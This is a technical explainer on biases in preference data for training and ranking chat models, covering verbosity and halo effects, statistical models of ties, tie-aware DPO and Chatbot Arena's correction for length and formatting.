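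*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to handle such habits. A language model answers nine questions about a conversation, on qualities such as naturalness and conciseness, and a small neural network uses the answers to predict what each human judge would say. Some of the network's parameters are specific to each judge. The network's predictions of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, were typically off by less than half a point, which was half the error of the language model's uncorrected ratings.

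NVIDIA also stopped using RewardBench. The best models scored above 95% by May 2025, which left little room for improvement, and parts of the test were flawed. For instance, correct mathematics solutions had the final answer in a box while wrong ones used a different layout, so a reward model could pass by recognising the box. In other parts, GPT-4 had decided which answer was better, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

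### Does verbosity predict the choice?

A separate verbosity score lets an analyst ask whether people choose wordier answers when correctness is the same. The simplest method is to take only the pairs in which both answers have the same correctness score and count how often the more verbose answer wins. A regression like OpenAI's adjustment for length can use all the pairs:

log odds that A wins = *a* × (correctness of A − correctness of B) + *b* × (verbosity of A − verbosity of B)

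The log odds here correspond to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model. The weight *b* is the amount each point of verbosity adds to the log odds when correctness is held fixed. If *b* were 0.4, an answer one point more verbose than an equally correct one would win about 60% of the time.

The correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 may look like an answer already. Wang and colleagues read it as a sign that verbosity had little influence on their annotators. But that figure doesn't hold correctness fixed. The standard formula for doing so, a partial correlation, is:

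(r<sub>hv</sub> − r<sub>hc</sub> × r<sub>cv</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>hc</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>cv</sub>²))

The letters stand for helpfulness, verbosity and correctness, so r<sub>hv</sub> is 0.06 and r<sub>hc</sub> is 0.943. The partial correlation depends heavily on r<sub>cv</sub>, the correlation between correctness and verbosity. If r<sub>cv</sub> is 0, the partial correlation is 0.18, which would be a modest liking for wordy answers. If it is 0.06, the partial correlation is 0.01. If it is 0.12, the partial correlation is −0.16, a modest dislike. Correctness and helpfulness are so closely related that a small change in r<sub>cv</sub> can reverse the conclusion, so an analyst has to calculate r<sub>cv</sub> from the data.

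HelpSteer's correctness score includes completeness, so holding it fixed removes the benefit of useful detail from *b* and leaves only what length adds beyond that, which suits an analyst looking for padding. But the correctness scores also contain mistakes. If longer answers tend to be more correct in ways the scores miss, *b* will include some of that difference and overstate the appeal of verbosity. NVIDIA's rule for ties lowers *b*, because it told annotators to prefer the shorter of equally good answers. A negative *b* might therefore only show that they followed instructions.

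The 2025 instructions go further and say that verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the choice. A reward model trained on the English data still favoured longer answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with errors inserted, and both exist in short and long versions. The model preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but 59.8% when the wrong one was long. For a model trained on the other languages, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%.

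This doesn't prove that the English annotators ignored their instructions, because longer responses in the training data may also have been more complete. The verbosity scores could help separate these explanations, but only if style didn't influence how annotators judged correctness.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested that assumption. They had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. To vary the style, they added one of four instructions to the request, telling the model to answer cautiously and uncertainly, authoritatively and persuasively, in simple words as if to a child, or in complex technical language. The annotators never saw these instructions.

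Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and the third scored how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those written in the ordinary style, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The style instructions therefore moved the crowdworkers' accuracy ratings in the opposite direction from the researchers' ratings.

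Complexity had a weaker effect. The crowdworkers reported factual errors at nearly the same rate regardless of complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. The crowdworkers also underestimated how repetitive both complex and assertive answers were.

The researchers acknowledge that their ratings in this experiment aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew the hypothesis and could see how confident each answer sounded. The instructions also changed more than tone. One model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about making sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Outright refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, and the team excluded them from the main results. These problems make it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from tone alone, but they don't explain why crowdworkers and researchers disagreed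 about the same answers.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). Different people rated style and quality, so one person's habits can't explain these correlations. Readers may like confident answers, or good answers may sound more confident, and the correlations alone don't show which is true.

### When one impression colours every score

In the halo effect, a judge's general impression of something affects their ratings of its separate qualities. Someone who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate and clearer than it is. Hosking and colleagues found signs of a negative halo effect when they showed annotators answers that the same model had written for different requests. Such answers should lose marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which the instructions told annotators to judge in absolute terms. Annotators still reported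 more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them.

High correlations between dimensions are the usual warning sign, but they can also occur because good answers are often good in several ways at once. Researchers who study essay marking call this "true halo", and they call the part that comes from the judge "illusory halo". Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015) wrote about distinguishing the two, in work cited by *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric ratings with preferences.

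The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is high enough to question whether annotators judged the two separately. Wang and colleagues think that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness now that nearly all answers are coherent. The definitions also overlap, since an answer that does everything the user asked gets full marks on both. Averaging several people's scores raises correlations too, by cancelling random errors. But the figures would look much the same if many annotators had given one score twice. Agreement between annotators was almost identical for the two dimensions at every stage of the project, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

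The low correlations for verbosity and complexity don't rule out a halo effect. A higher score on either scale is neither better nor worse, so an annotator who likes an answer has no reason to raise or lower the score. Coherence is a better test because higher scores are desirable. Its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.50, but the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, which left little room for coherence scores to rise with helpfulness.

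A more informative check needs the individual annotators' scores. The analyst correlates correctness and coherence scores from the same annotator, then correlates one annotator's correctness scores with another's coherence scores for the same answers. Suppose the first correlation is 0.6 and the second is 0.35. True halo would appear in both, so the extra 0.25 comes from how the individual annotator saw the answer. That could be a halo effect, or one annotator may have spotted a contradiction that the other missed and rightly lowered both scores. Reading a sample of the answers would help to decide between these explanations.

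Having different people rate each dimension prevents a score on one from carrying over directly to the next, but it costs more and doesn't fully solve the problem. The people who found imaginary errors in misplaced answers did not rate overall quality, but they had probably formed an overall impression anyway, as Hosking and colleagues suspect. The researchers suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators as partial remedies.

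HelpSteer defines verbosity precisely. Its instructions say that an answer can be succinct even if it is wrong, and that a long answer is verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from insight. This warns annotators not to confuse verbosity with quality, as a halo effect would lead them to do. The instructions also include tick-boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or a contradiction, which are harder to fill in from a general impression than a score out of 4 is. NVIDIA hasn't tested how much either measure reduces the halo effect, and higher agreement between annotators wouldn't be enough to show a reduction.

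Poor definitions can make judgements worse. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of answers, first using rubrics written by people and then using rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. They did worse with Gemini's rubrics. Under the same conditions, Gemini's own accuracy was 83% with the human-written rubrics and 54%, little better than guessing, with its own. Two annotators are too few to estimate the effect on people precisely, but the result is a good reason to test a rubric on pairs with known answers before paying for thousands of ratings.

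## How ties are recorded and used

Datasets record at least four different events as ties, sometimes when no judge chose a tie. For example, NVIDIA averaged opposite choices and got zeros, which were stored as ties.

| What happened | What four judges might record if the form allowed it | What a plain "tie" loses |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are good | Four ties, with high ratings for both answers | That either answer would do |
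| Both answers are bad | Four ties, with low ratings for both answers | That the user still needs an answer |
| Nobody can detect a difference | Ties, with perhaps a slight lean each way | Whether a closer look would find one |
| The judges are split | Two strong votes for each answer | That people care, and disagree |

If two models are asked for the capital of Australia, they tie whether both correctly answer "Canberra" or both wrongly answer "Sydney". The Bradley–Terry formula treats these ties the same because the score gap is zero in both cases. Distinguishing them requires separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons or a separate rating for each answer, as in HelpSteer. Annotators can also mark both answers as bad and still vote for the better one. *PARIKSHA*'s judges often chose a winner between two answers that both contained fabrications.

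### When the judges split

A dataset with one vote per pair can't show whether annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreement in two datasets with several votes per pair, and published the individual votes. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or call either answer slightly or significantly better. The researchers also used HelpSteer2, including the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped because annotators disagreed too much. They converted each annotator's helpfulness scores for the two answers into a preference, counting a difference of 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant.

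A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every vote was a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Averaging those votes could produce a number close to zero, which would look like indifference.

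The researchers read samples of disagreements from both datasets and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and requests with more than one reasonable reading to 20% and 22%. Errors, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The percentages are rough, because agreement was only moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58) when three of the researchers sorted the same 50 new examples from each dataset.

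These splits complicate the search for proxy features. If half of the judges want longer answers and half want shorter ones, a regression on all the votes will give length a weight close to zero, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models score such pairs. A model trained by regression on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called equal. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those with strong votes both ways. The researchers conclude that reward models treat splits much like agreed preferences. This slightly overstates the result, since 1.22 is halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and for ties. However, the model did predict larger gaps for the strongest splits, where smaller gaps would be preferable.

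Language models acting as judges were no better. With a prompt from an Arena benchmark, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a winner, and 42.6% of the pairs where they agreed on a tie. This can unfairly penalize a chatbot. When the researchers searched another benchmark for its 50 most divisive prompts, they found 21 where people would probably disagree about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse. For these prompts, the benchmark's automatic judge always preferred the answer that complied.

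As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict each answer's average score and how widely people's scores would vary around it. On MultiPref, this model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at detecting disagreement. Given one strongly split pair and one pair with high agreement, it would rank the split pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. A developer who wants to know whether people disagree about a pair still has to ask several of them.

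### Discarding ties

Many developers simply discard ties. This is common in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO derives an answer's score from how much more probable the chatbot has become to write it since training began:

score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the constant β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its starting behaviour. DPO puts the two answers' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, so every pair needs a winner. Meta's Llama 3 team trained on pairs where the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with similar answers, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Qwen2's developers generated several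 answers to each prompt and trained on only the best and worst, as ranked by a reward model.

A statistical argument supports this. Suppose 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. The ideal training signal would weight the two outcomes 0.6 and 0.4, but a single vote weights them 1 and 0. The error is smaller when 95% of people would prefer the same answer. Collecting more votes on the close pairs would also correct the error, but estimating a probability near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 votes per pair.

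Lin, Lu and colleagues tested the argument on Anthropic's comparisons in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025). They trained a first reward model on all the pairs set aside for this and used it to estimate the score gap within each pair. They then kept only the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a second reward model on those, and used it to train a chatbot. GPT-4 compared the chatbot's answers with those Anthropic's annotators had chosen.

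| Chatbot | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, largest gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The last two columns give the best result from several subset sizes, so their figures are probably a little too high. Both columns were selected this way, however, and the large-gap subsets did clearly better for all three chatbots. Keeping much less than half of the data generally made the results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of human preferences from the remaining pairs.

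The second reward models were no more accurate on held-out votes than the first. Their calibrated accuracy rose, but this measure averages the win probabilities implied by a model's own scores, so it can rise when the model becomes more confident. The evidence for filtering therefore comes from the finished chatbots, while OpenAI's contrary result for low-confidence labels came from testing the reward model.

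A model estimated the gaps in this experiment, and Anthropic's annotators had not called any of the discarded pairs ties. Many of the labels were doubtful, though. When GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the original label less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest. This is a good reason to drop close pairs when annotators had to pick a winner and their labels are unreliable. Ties that a judge deliberately recorded may still be worth using, because they don't name a false winner.

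### Giving a tie its own probability

Statisticians worked out how to use recorded ties long before anyone trained a chatbot. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model starts by assuming that the gap a judge perceives between two answers is the true gap, Δ, plus a random error. Suppose the error has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the judge picks A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, then A wins with probability σ(Δ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

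Now suppose the judge cannot detect small differences. The perceived gap has to pass a threshold, α, before the judge votes for either side:

- A wins if the perceived gap is above α, so P(A) = σ(Δ − α).
- B wins if it is below −α, so P(B) = σ(−Δ − α).
- Anything in between is a tie, so P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

Writing out σ and collecting the terms turns the last line into:

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

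With a threshold of 0.5 and a gap of 1, A wins with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62, and B wins with probability σ(−1.5), or 0.18, which leaves 0.20 for a tie. If the gap is 0, each answer wins with probability 0.38 and the tie probability is 0.24. At a gap of 3, the tie probability falls to 0.05. Setting the threshold to zero removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The threshold has a side effect. In the example with a gap of 1, A wins 3.4 times as often as B, while the Bradley–Terry formula would give 2.7 times. Davidson, in 1970, wanted a model in which offering a tie leaves that ratio alone, in keeping with a principle known as Luce's choice axiom. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that ties are most common between equals. These two requirements are enough to derive the formula:

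1. The ratio P(A) / P(B) has to equal e^Δ. Writing P(A) = k × e^(Δ/2) and P(B) = k × e^(−Δ/2) satisfies this for any positive k.
2. The geometric mean of the two is √(P(A) × P(B)) = k, because the exponentials cancel. So P(tie) = c × k, where c sets how common ties are.
3. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so k = 1 / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + c).

The result is:

P(A) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + c)

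P(tie) = c / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + c)

Papers write c differently, which matters when copying a setting from one to another. Chen and colleagues write it as 2ν. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies both models to right-or-wrong test results, writes it as ν. With ν set to 1, equal competitors tie half the time in the first version and a third of the time in the second. In right-or-wrong results, a tie means both LLMs were right or both were wrong, so the tie count mixes "both good" with "both bad".

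### What dropping or splitting ties does to the scores

Whether it is safe to discard ties depends on which of the two models applies. The table shows a pair with a true score gap of 1, and both models are set so that answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time. The last two columns show the gap an analyst would estimate with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula after dropping the ties or counting each one as half a win for each side.

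| How judges behave | A wins | B wins | Tie | Estimated gap, ties dropped | Estimated gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no ties | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, α = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Davidson, c = 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Dropping ties does not distort the gap if judges behave as Davidson assumed, but exaggerates it if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. Splitting ties shrinks the gap in both cases, by a quarter under Davidson's assumptions and slightly under Rao and Kupper's. An analyst who has kept the ties can fit both models and see which describes the votes better. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) splits ties when ranking with Bradley–Terry and models them when ranking with Davidson.

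Neither model fits real votes well in its original form. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both to about 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots; 20.4% of the comparisons were ties. The errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10% because the models used a single tie parameter for every pair of chatbots, while some pairs tied more often than their scores implied and others less often.

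Ameli and colleagues therefore let the tie parameter vary from pair to pair. A free parameter for each of the 3,455 pairs in the dataset would have risked overfitting, so they added a contribution from each chatbot to get the pair's parameter. This reduced the errors in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude. The version they illustrate has 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in all, so a close fit to 3,455 tie counts is not surprising in itself. The rankings changed much less than the fit did. The top chatbots kept stable places under every model, and the choice of model affected the lower places more.

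### Training on ties

A tie-aware reward model can learn from pairs that developers usually throw away. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give a theoretical reason to want one. They assume that people perceive answers as Rao and Kupper described, but that the form makes them choose a winner, and that they toss a mental coin whenever they would have called a tie. A reward model trained on those votes with the ordinary formula then learns gaps that are too small. The effect is the same as splitting ties evenly. With θ = e^α, the learned gap is:

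Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))]

At a threshold of 0.5, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.94, as in the table. If judges are less discerning and would call equal answers a tie half the time (θ = 3), it shrinks to 0.77. The gap never shrinks by more than log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.51 in the second. For old datasets whose forms had no tie option, Liu and colleagues build this shrinkage into the training formula so that the model recovers the larger gap.

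People who have to choose between two equal answers may not choose at random. They may fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer one. Suppose 100 pairs are true ties and the longer answer gets 65 of the votes. The data would then show a preference for length that no judge would have expressed if the form had offered a tie. NVIDIA's instruction to pick the shorter of two otherwise equal answers creates evidence of a preference for shorter answers instead. A tie option prevents these votes based on length, provided that judges use it.

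Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of replies from Anthropic's data. A user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. In one reply, the assistant asked what kind of running they were interested in, and in the other, what kind of program they were looking for. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two replies almost identical scores on average, yet one is recorded as the winner. Liu and colleagues had no suitable human-labelled ties, so they used open-source language models to add tie labels to an existing preference dataset. Chatbots fine-tuned with the tie-aware formula consistently outperformed those fine-tuned with the ordinary one. They name the lack of human labels as the study's main limitation, and the result may partly reflect how the language models labelled ties.

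Chen and colleagues built tie-aware versions of DPO from the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas. In both versions, training widens the score gap in the winner's favor when the dataset records a win, as in standard DPO, and narrows the gap when it records a tie. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded outcome. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the chatbot's scores put them 2 points apart. If the dataset records a win for the higher-scoring answer, the standard DPO penalty is 0.13, down from 0.69 at a gap of 0, so training pushes the scores apart. If it records a tie, the Rao–Kupper penalty is 1.40, up from 0.69 at a gap of 0, so training brings the scores back together. The Rao–Kupper figures use the researchers' setting, in which equal answers tie half the time.

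They tested the method on translation from Chinese and French into English and on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. These datasets also had no ties labelled by people. For the translation data, they generated 32 versions of each sentence with a model and scored them against a reference translation with an automatic measure. The best and worst versions formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two distinct versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and counted the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

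Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if they had winners made the chatbots worse at all three tasks, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. With the tie-aware versions, adding the ties left performance about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the trained models stayed closer to their starting behaviour. This is useful because drifting far from the starting model can introduce faults that the comparisons never covered. But the ties did not noticeably improve the best translations or summaries.

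Training on ties taught the model to recognise them. On held-out pairs of translations, half clear and half tied, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties under the Rao–Kupper rule. The tie-aware version identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. The ordinary model usually gave one of the two tied translations a probability of winning close to 1, although the researchers had picked those pairs for being nearly equal.

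Both papers appeared in autumn 2024 and called for tests on ties that people had labelled. MultiPref would suit such a test because its annotators could declare ties. It could also show whether ties that annotators agree on need different treatment from split votes. The tie-aware formulas pull the two answers' scores together in either case, while Zhang and colleagues' reward model can give both answers the same average score and still predict that people will disagree.

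### Skipping ties in a ranking

Rankings use a tie between two answers as evidence about the models that wrote them. In the Elo system, each comparison changes a model's rating by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose K is 32 and a model rated 1,100 ties with one rated 1,000. The higher-rated model's expected result was 0.64, so it loses 4.5 points and the other gains 4.5. Their ratings move closer together because the tie suggests that the models are closer in ability than their ratings implied.

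Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubted that a tie means this. They used three datasets from Arena: 106,000 text comparisons among 55 models, 24,000 comparisons of search assistants, and 30,000 comparisons of models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties. This share is higher than in Ameli and colleagues' data, but two tie rates are comparable only if both datasets counted the same votes as ties.

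The researchers went through the votes in order, using the current ratings to predict each one as a win, a loss or a tie before updating the ratings. They predicted a tie when the two expected results were close enough. They tested four rating systems this way, running each once with the usual updates and once with the ratings left unchanged after every tie. They still included ties when scoring the predictions.

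| Rating system | Average gain in accuracy from skipping tie updates |
|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill, designed for matching players on Xbox Live | 0.5% |

These gains are relative, so the changes in percentage points are smaller. On the search assistants, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from having fewer updates. It also didn't come from predicting ties less well, because the systems that skipped tie updates were better at every setting when Tang and colleagues varied how readily the systems predicted a tie.

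Ties may depend more on the prompts than on the models. The team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35 in 100 comparisons ended in a tie on other prompts, about 48 in 100 would do so on the easiest ones. Any competent model can answer an easy question, and an objective question may have only one right answer. Prompts at most other levels were no more or less likely than average to produce a tie, although the most subjective ones produced fewer.

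Across all 106,000 comparisons, ties were about as common between models with similar ratings as between models with dissimilar ones. The risk ratio for ties fell slightly, to between 0.89 and 0.96, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

A language model rated the prompts, and easy prompts are often objective too, so the two effects may overlap. But if ties cluster on easy and objective requests, a developer who discards ties also shifts the training data towards difficult and subjective prompts, away from what users typically ask.

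### Close models and close answers

Rao and Kupper's formula makes a tie more likely when two scores are close, but Tang and colleagues found almost no such link in the Arena data. Part of the explanation for this apparent conflict is that the formula predicts only a weak link when gaps are small. With a threshold of 0.5, widening the gap from 0 to 0.5 (about 87 Elo points) lowers the tie probability only from 24% to 23%, and at a gap of 1 it is still 20%.

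The more important explanation is that a reward model scores particular answers, while a chatbot's rating averages over all the prompts it was rated on. Two chatbots with equal ratings can therefore give answers of very different quality to the same prompt, and a strong and a weak chatbot can give equally good ones.

Ties can depend only on the gap between answers and not on the gap between models. In an invented example of this, judges follow the Rao–Kupper formula with a threshold of 0.5, and half of the prompts are easy.

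| Models | Gap on easy prompts | Gap on hard prompts | Average gap | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stronger | 0 | A's answer is always 2 points better | 1 | 18% |
| A and B are equal | 0 | 2 points, in A's favour half the time and in B's the other half | 0 | 18% |

The tie probability is 24% on every easy prompt and 11% on every hard one, so both pairs of models tie 18% of the time. An analyst who looked only at ratings would conclude that closeness is unrelated to ties, but would find the link that Rao and Kupper described by looking at the answers.

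This also explains why Ameli and colleagues could improve the fit by letting tie parameters differ between pairs. How often two chatbots tie depends on which prompts they get and whether they fail on the same ones, and their average scores don't capture either. In the extreme case, where every pair in Davidson's model has its own freely fitted value of c, the number of ties determines c, and the wins and losses alone determine the scores. The ranking is then the same as if the analyst had dropped every tie.

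So a developer can reasonably use ties to train a reward model and leave them out when updating a leaderboard. The example shows only that the two findings are compatible. Testing whether this happens in practice requires separate ratings for each answer. An analyst could then check whether judges declare more ties when two answers have similar ratings, and whether the models' average ratings help predict ties once the answers' own ratings are known.

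## Chatbot Arena's correction for length and formatting

The votes that Tang and colleagues analysed came from Arena, a free site where anyone can judge models without being hired or trained. Users type their own prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer side by side under the labels A and B. Users vote for the better answer, or keep chatting with both models until they prefer one, and learn the models' names only after voting. If they can't choose, they can press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months.

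Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they doubted that such a varied crowd could apply one rubric consistently. Arena therefore asks voters only which answer is better, and has no rule like NVIDIA's about picking the shorter of two equal answers. They found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This suggests that the voters weren't careless, but the experts may have shared the crowd's preference for long answers.

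Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. But some come to test chatbots rather than to get something done, and they reuse the same test questions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a filter that thins out the most repeated prompts removed around 10% of votes in July 2025. Arena also discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, such as by asking its name. These made up less than 4% of votes.

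It takes more votes to tell closely matched models apart, so Arena showed those pairs more often. It then weighted each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's chance of selection, so that the scores reflect an even mix of opponents.

### Adding style to the regression

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of August 2024, the research group that then ran Arena took up two puzzles. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' anecdotes suggested. The group suspected that voters were rewarding presentation, so it extended the Bradley–Terry regression in much the same way as OpenAI had for summaries:

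log odds that A wins = score of A's model − score of B's model + *g*₁ × length + *g*₂ × lists + *g*₃ × headers + *g*₄ × bold

The last four terms compare answer A with answer B. Length is measured in tokens, and the other three are counts of Markdown elements, the symbols that chat sites display as lists, headings and bold type. As in OpenAI's version, ranking the models by their scores alone estimates how they would rank if the two answers in every pair had the same length and formatting.

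LMSYS measured each difference as a share of the two answers' total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

This gives −20/1,020, or −0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and −20/60, or −0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in the first pair, while in the second pair, one answer is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale, so that each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference, which is roughly a typical difference for that feature.

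The formula is a close relative of the log ratio that OpenAI used:

(A − B) / (A + B) = tanh(½ × log(A / B))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. For small differences, Arena's measure is about half of OpenAI's. For large ones it levels off, so an answer ten times as long as the other counts for only about two and a half times as much as one twice as long. This suits length better than formatting, because if one answer has no headings, the published formula gives the same value whether the other has one heading or ten.

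LMSYS compares its measure with the one in length-controlled AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that uses GPT-4 instead of human judges, and its length-controlled version also adds a length term to a regression. That term uses tanh((A − B) / *s*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The table compares the three measures on four pairs of answers, assuming for AlpacaEval that *s* is 200 tokens.

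| Lengths in tokens | OpenAI's log ratio | Arena, before rescaling | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 and 500 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 40 and 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 400 and 200 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 and 100 | 2.30 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

AlpacaEval's length correction treats 20 extra tokens the same in a short answer as in a long one, while Arena's treats any doubling in length the same. Which is better depends on how judges perceive length, which may differ between GPT-4 and people.

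### How much style was worth

LMSYS ran the regression with all four style terms, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The weights are in log odds, so if two models are evenly matched and one gives an answer longer by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to 43 Elo points. Increasing the number of lists by one standard deviation raises the chance of winning only to 50.8%, and headers and bold type have even smaller effects.

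The weight on lists is 0.111 when the regression leaves out length, and it falls by almost three quarters when length is included. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the higher weight partly reflected the effect of length.

The small formatting weights seem to conflict with the advantage of about 19 percentage points that Movva and colleagues found for formatted answers on Arena. The results differ partly because they measured the effect of a formatted style as a whole, while each Arena weight measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in one formatting element. Arena's regression also gives every model its own score. If a model formats nearly all of its answers, that score absorbs much of the benefit, and the formatting weights capture only the effect of departures from the model's usual formatting.

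The corrections still moved some models a long way.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2, 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5, 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14, 7 |

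Arena calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lay above its own, so several models share a place. xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from a shared 6th to 18th. Scores in the middle of the table were close together, so a modest change in score could move a model many places. Claude 3 Opus came 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which style terms the regression included. LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank was the same with both corrections as with none, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

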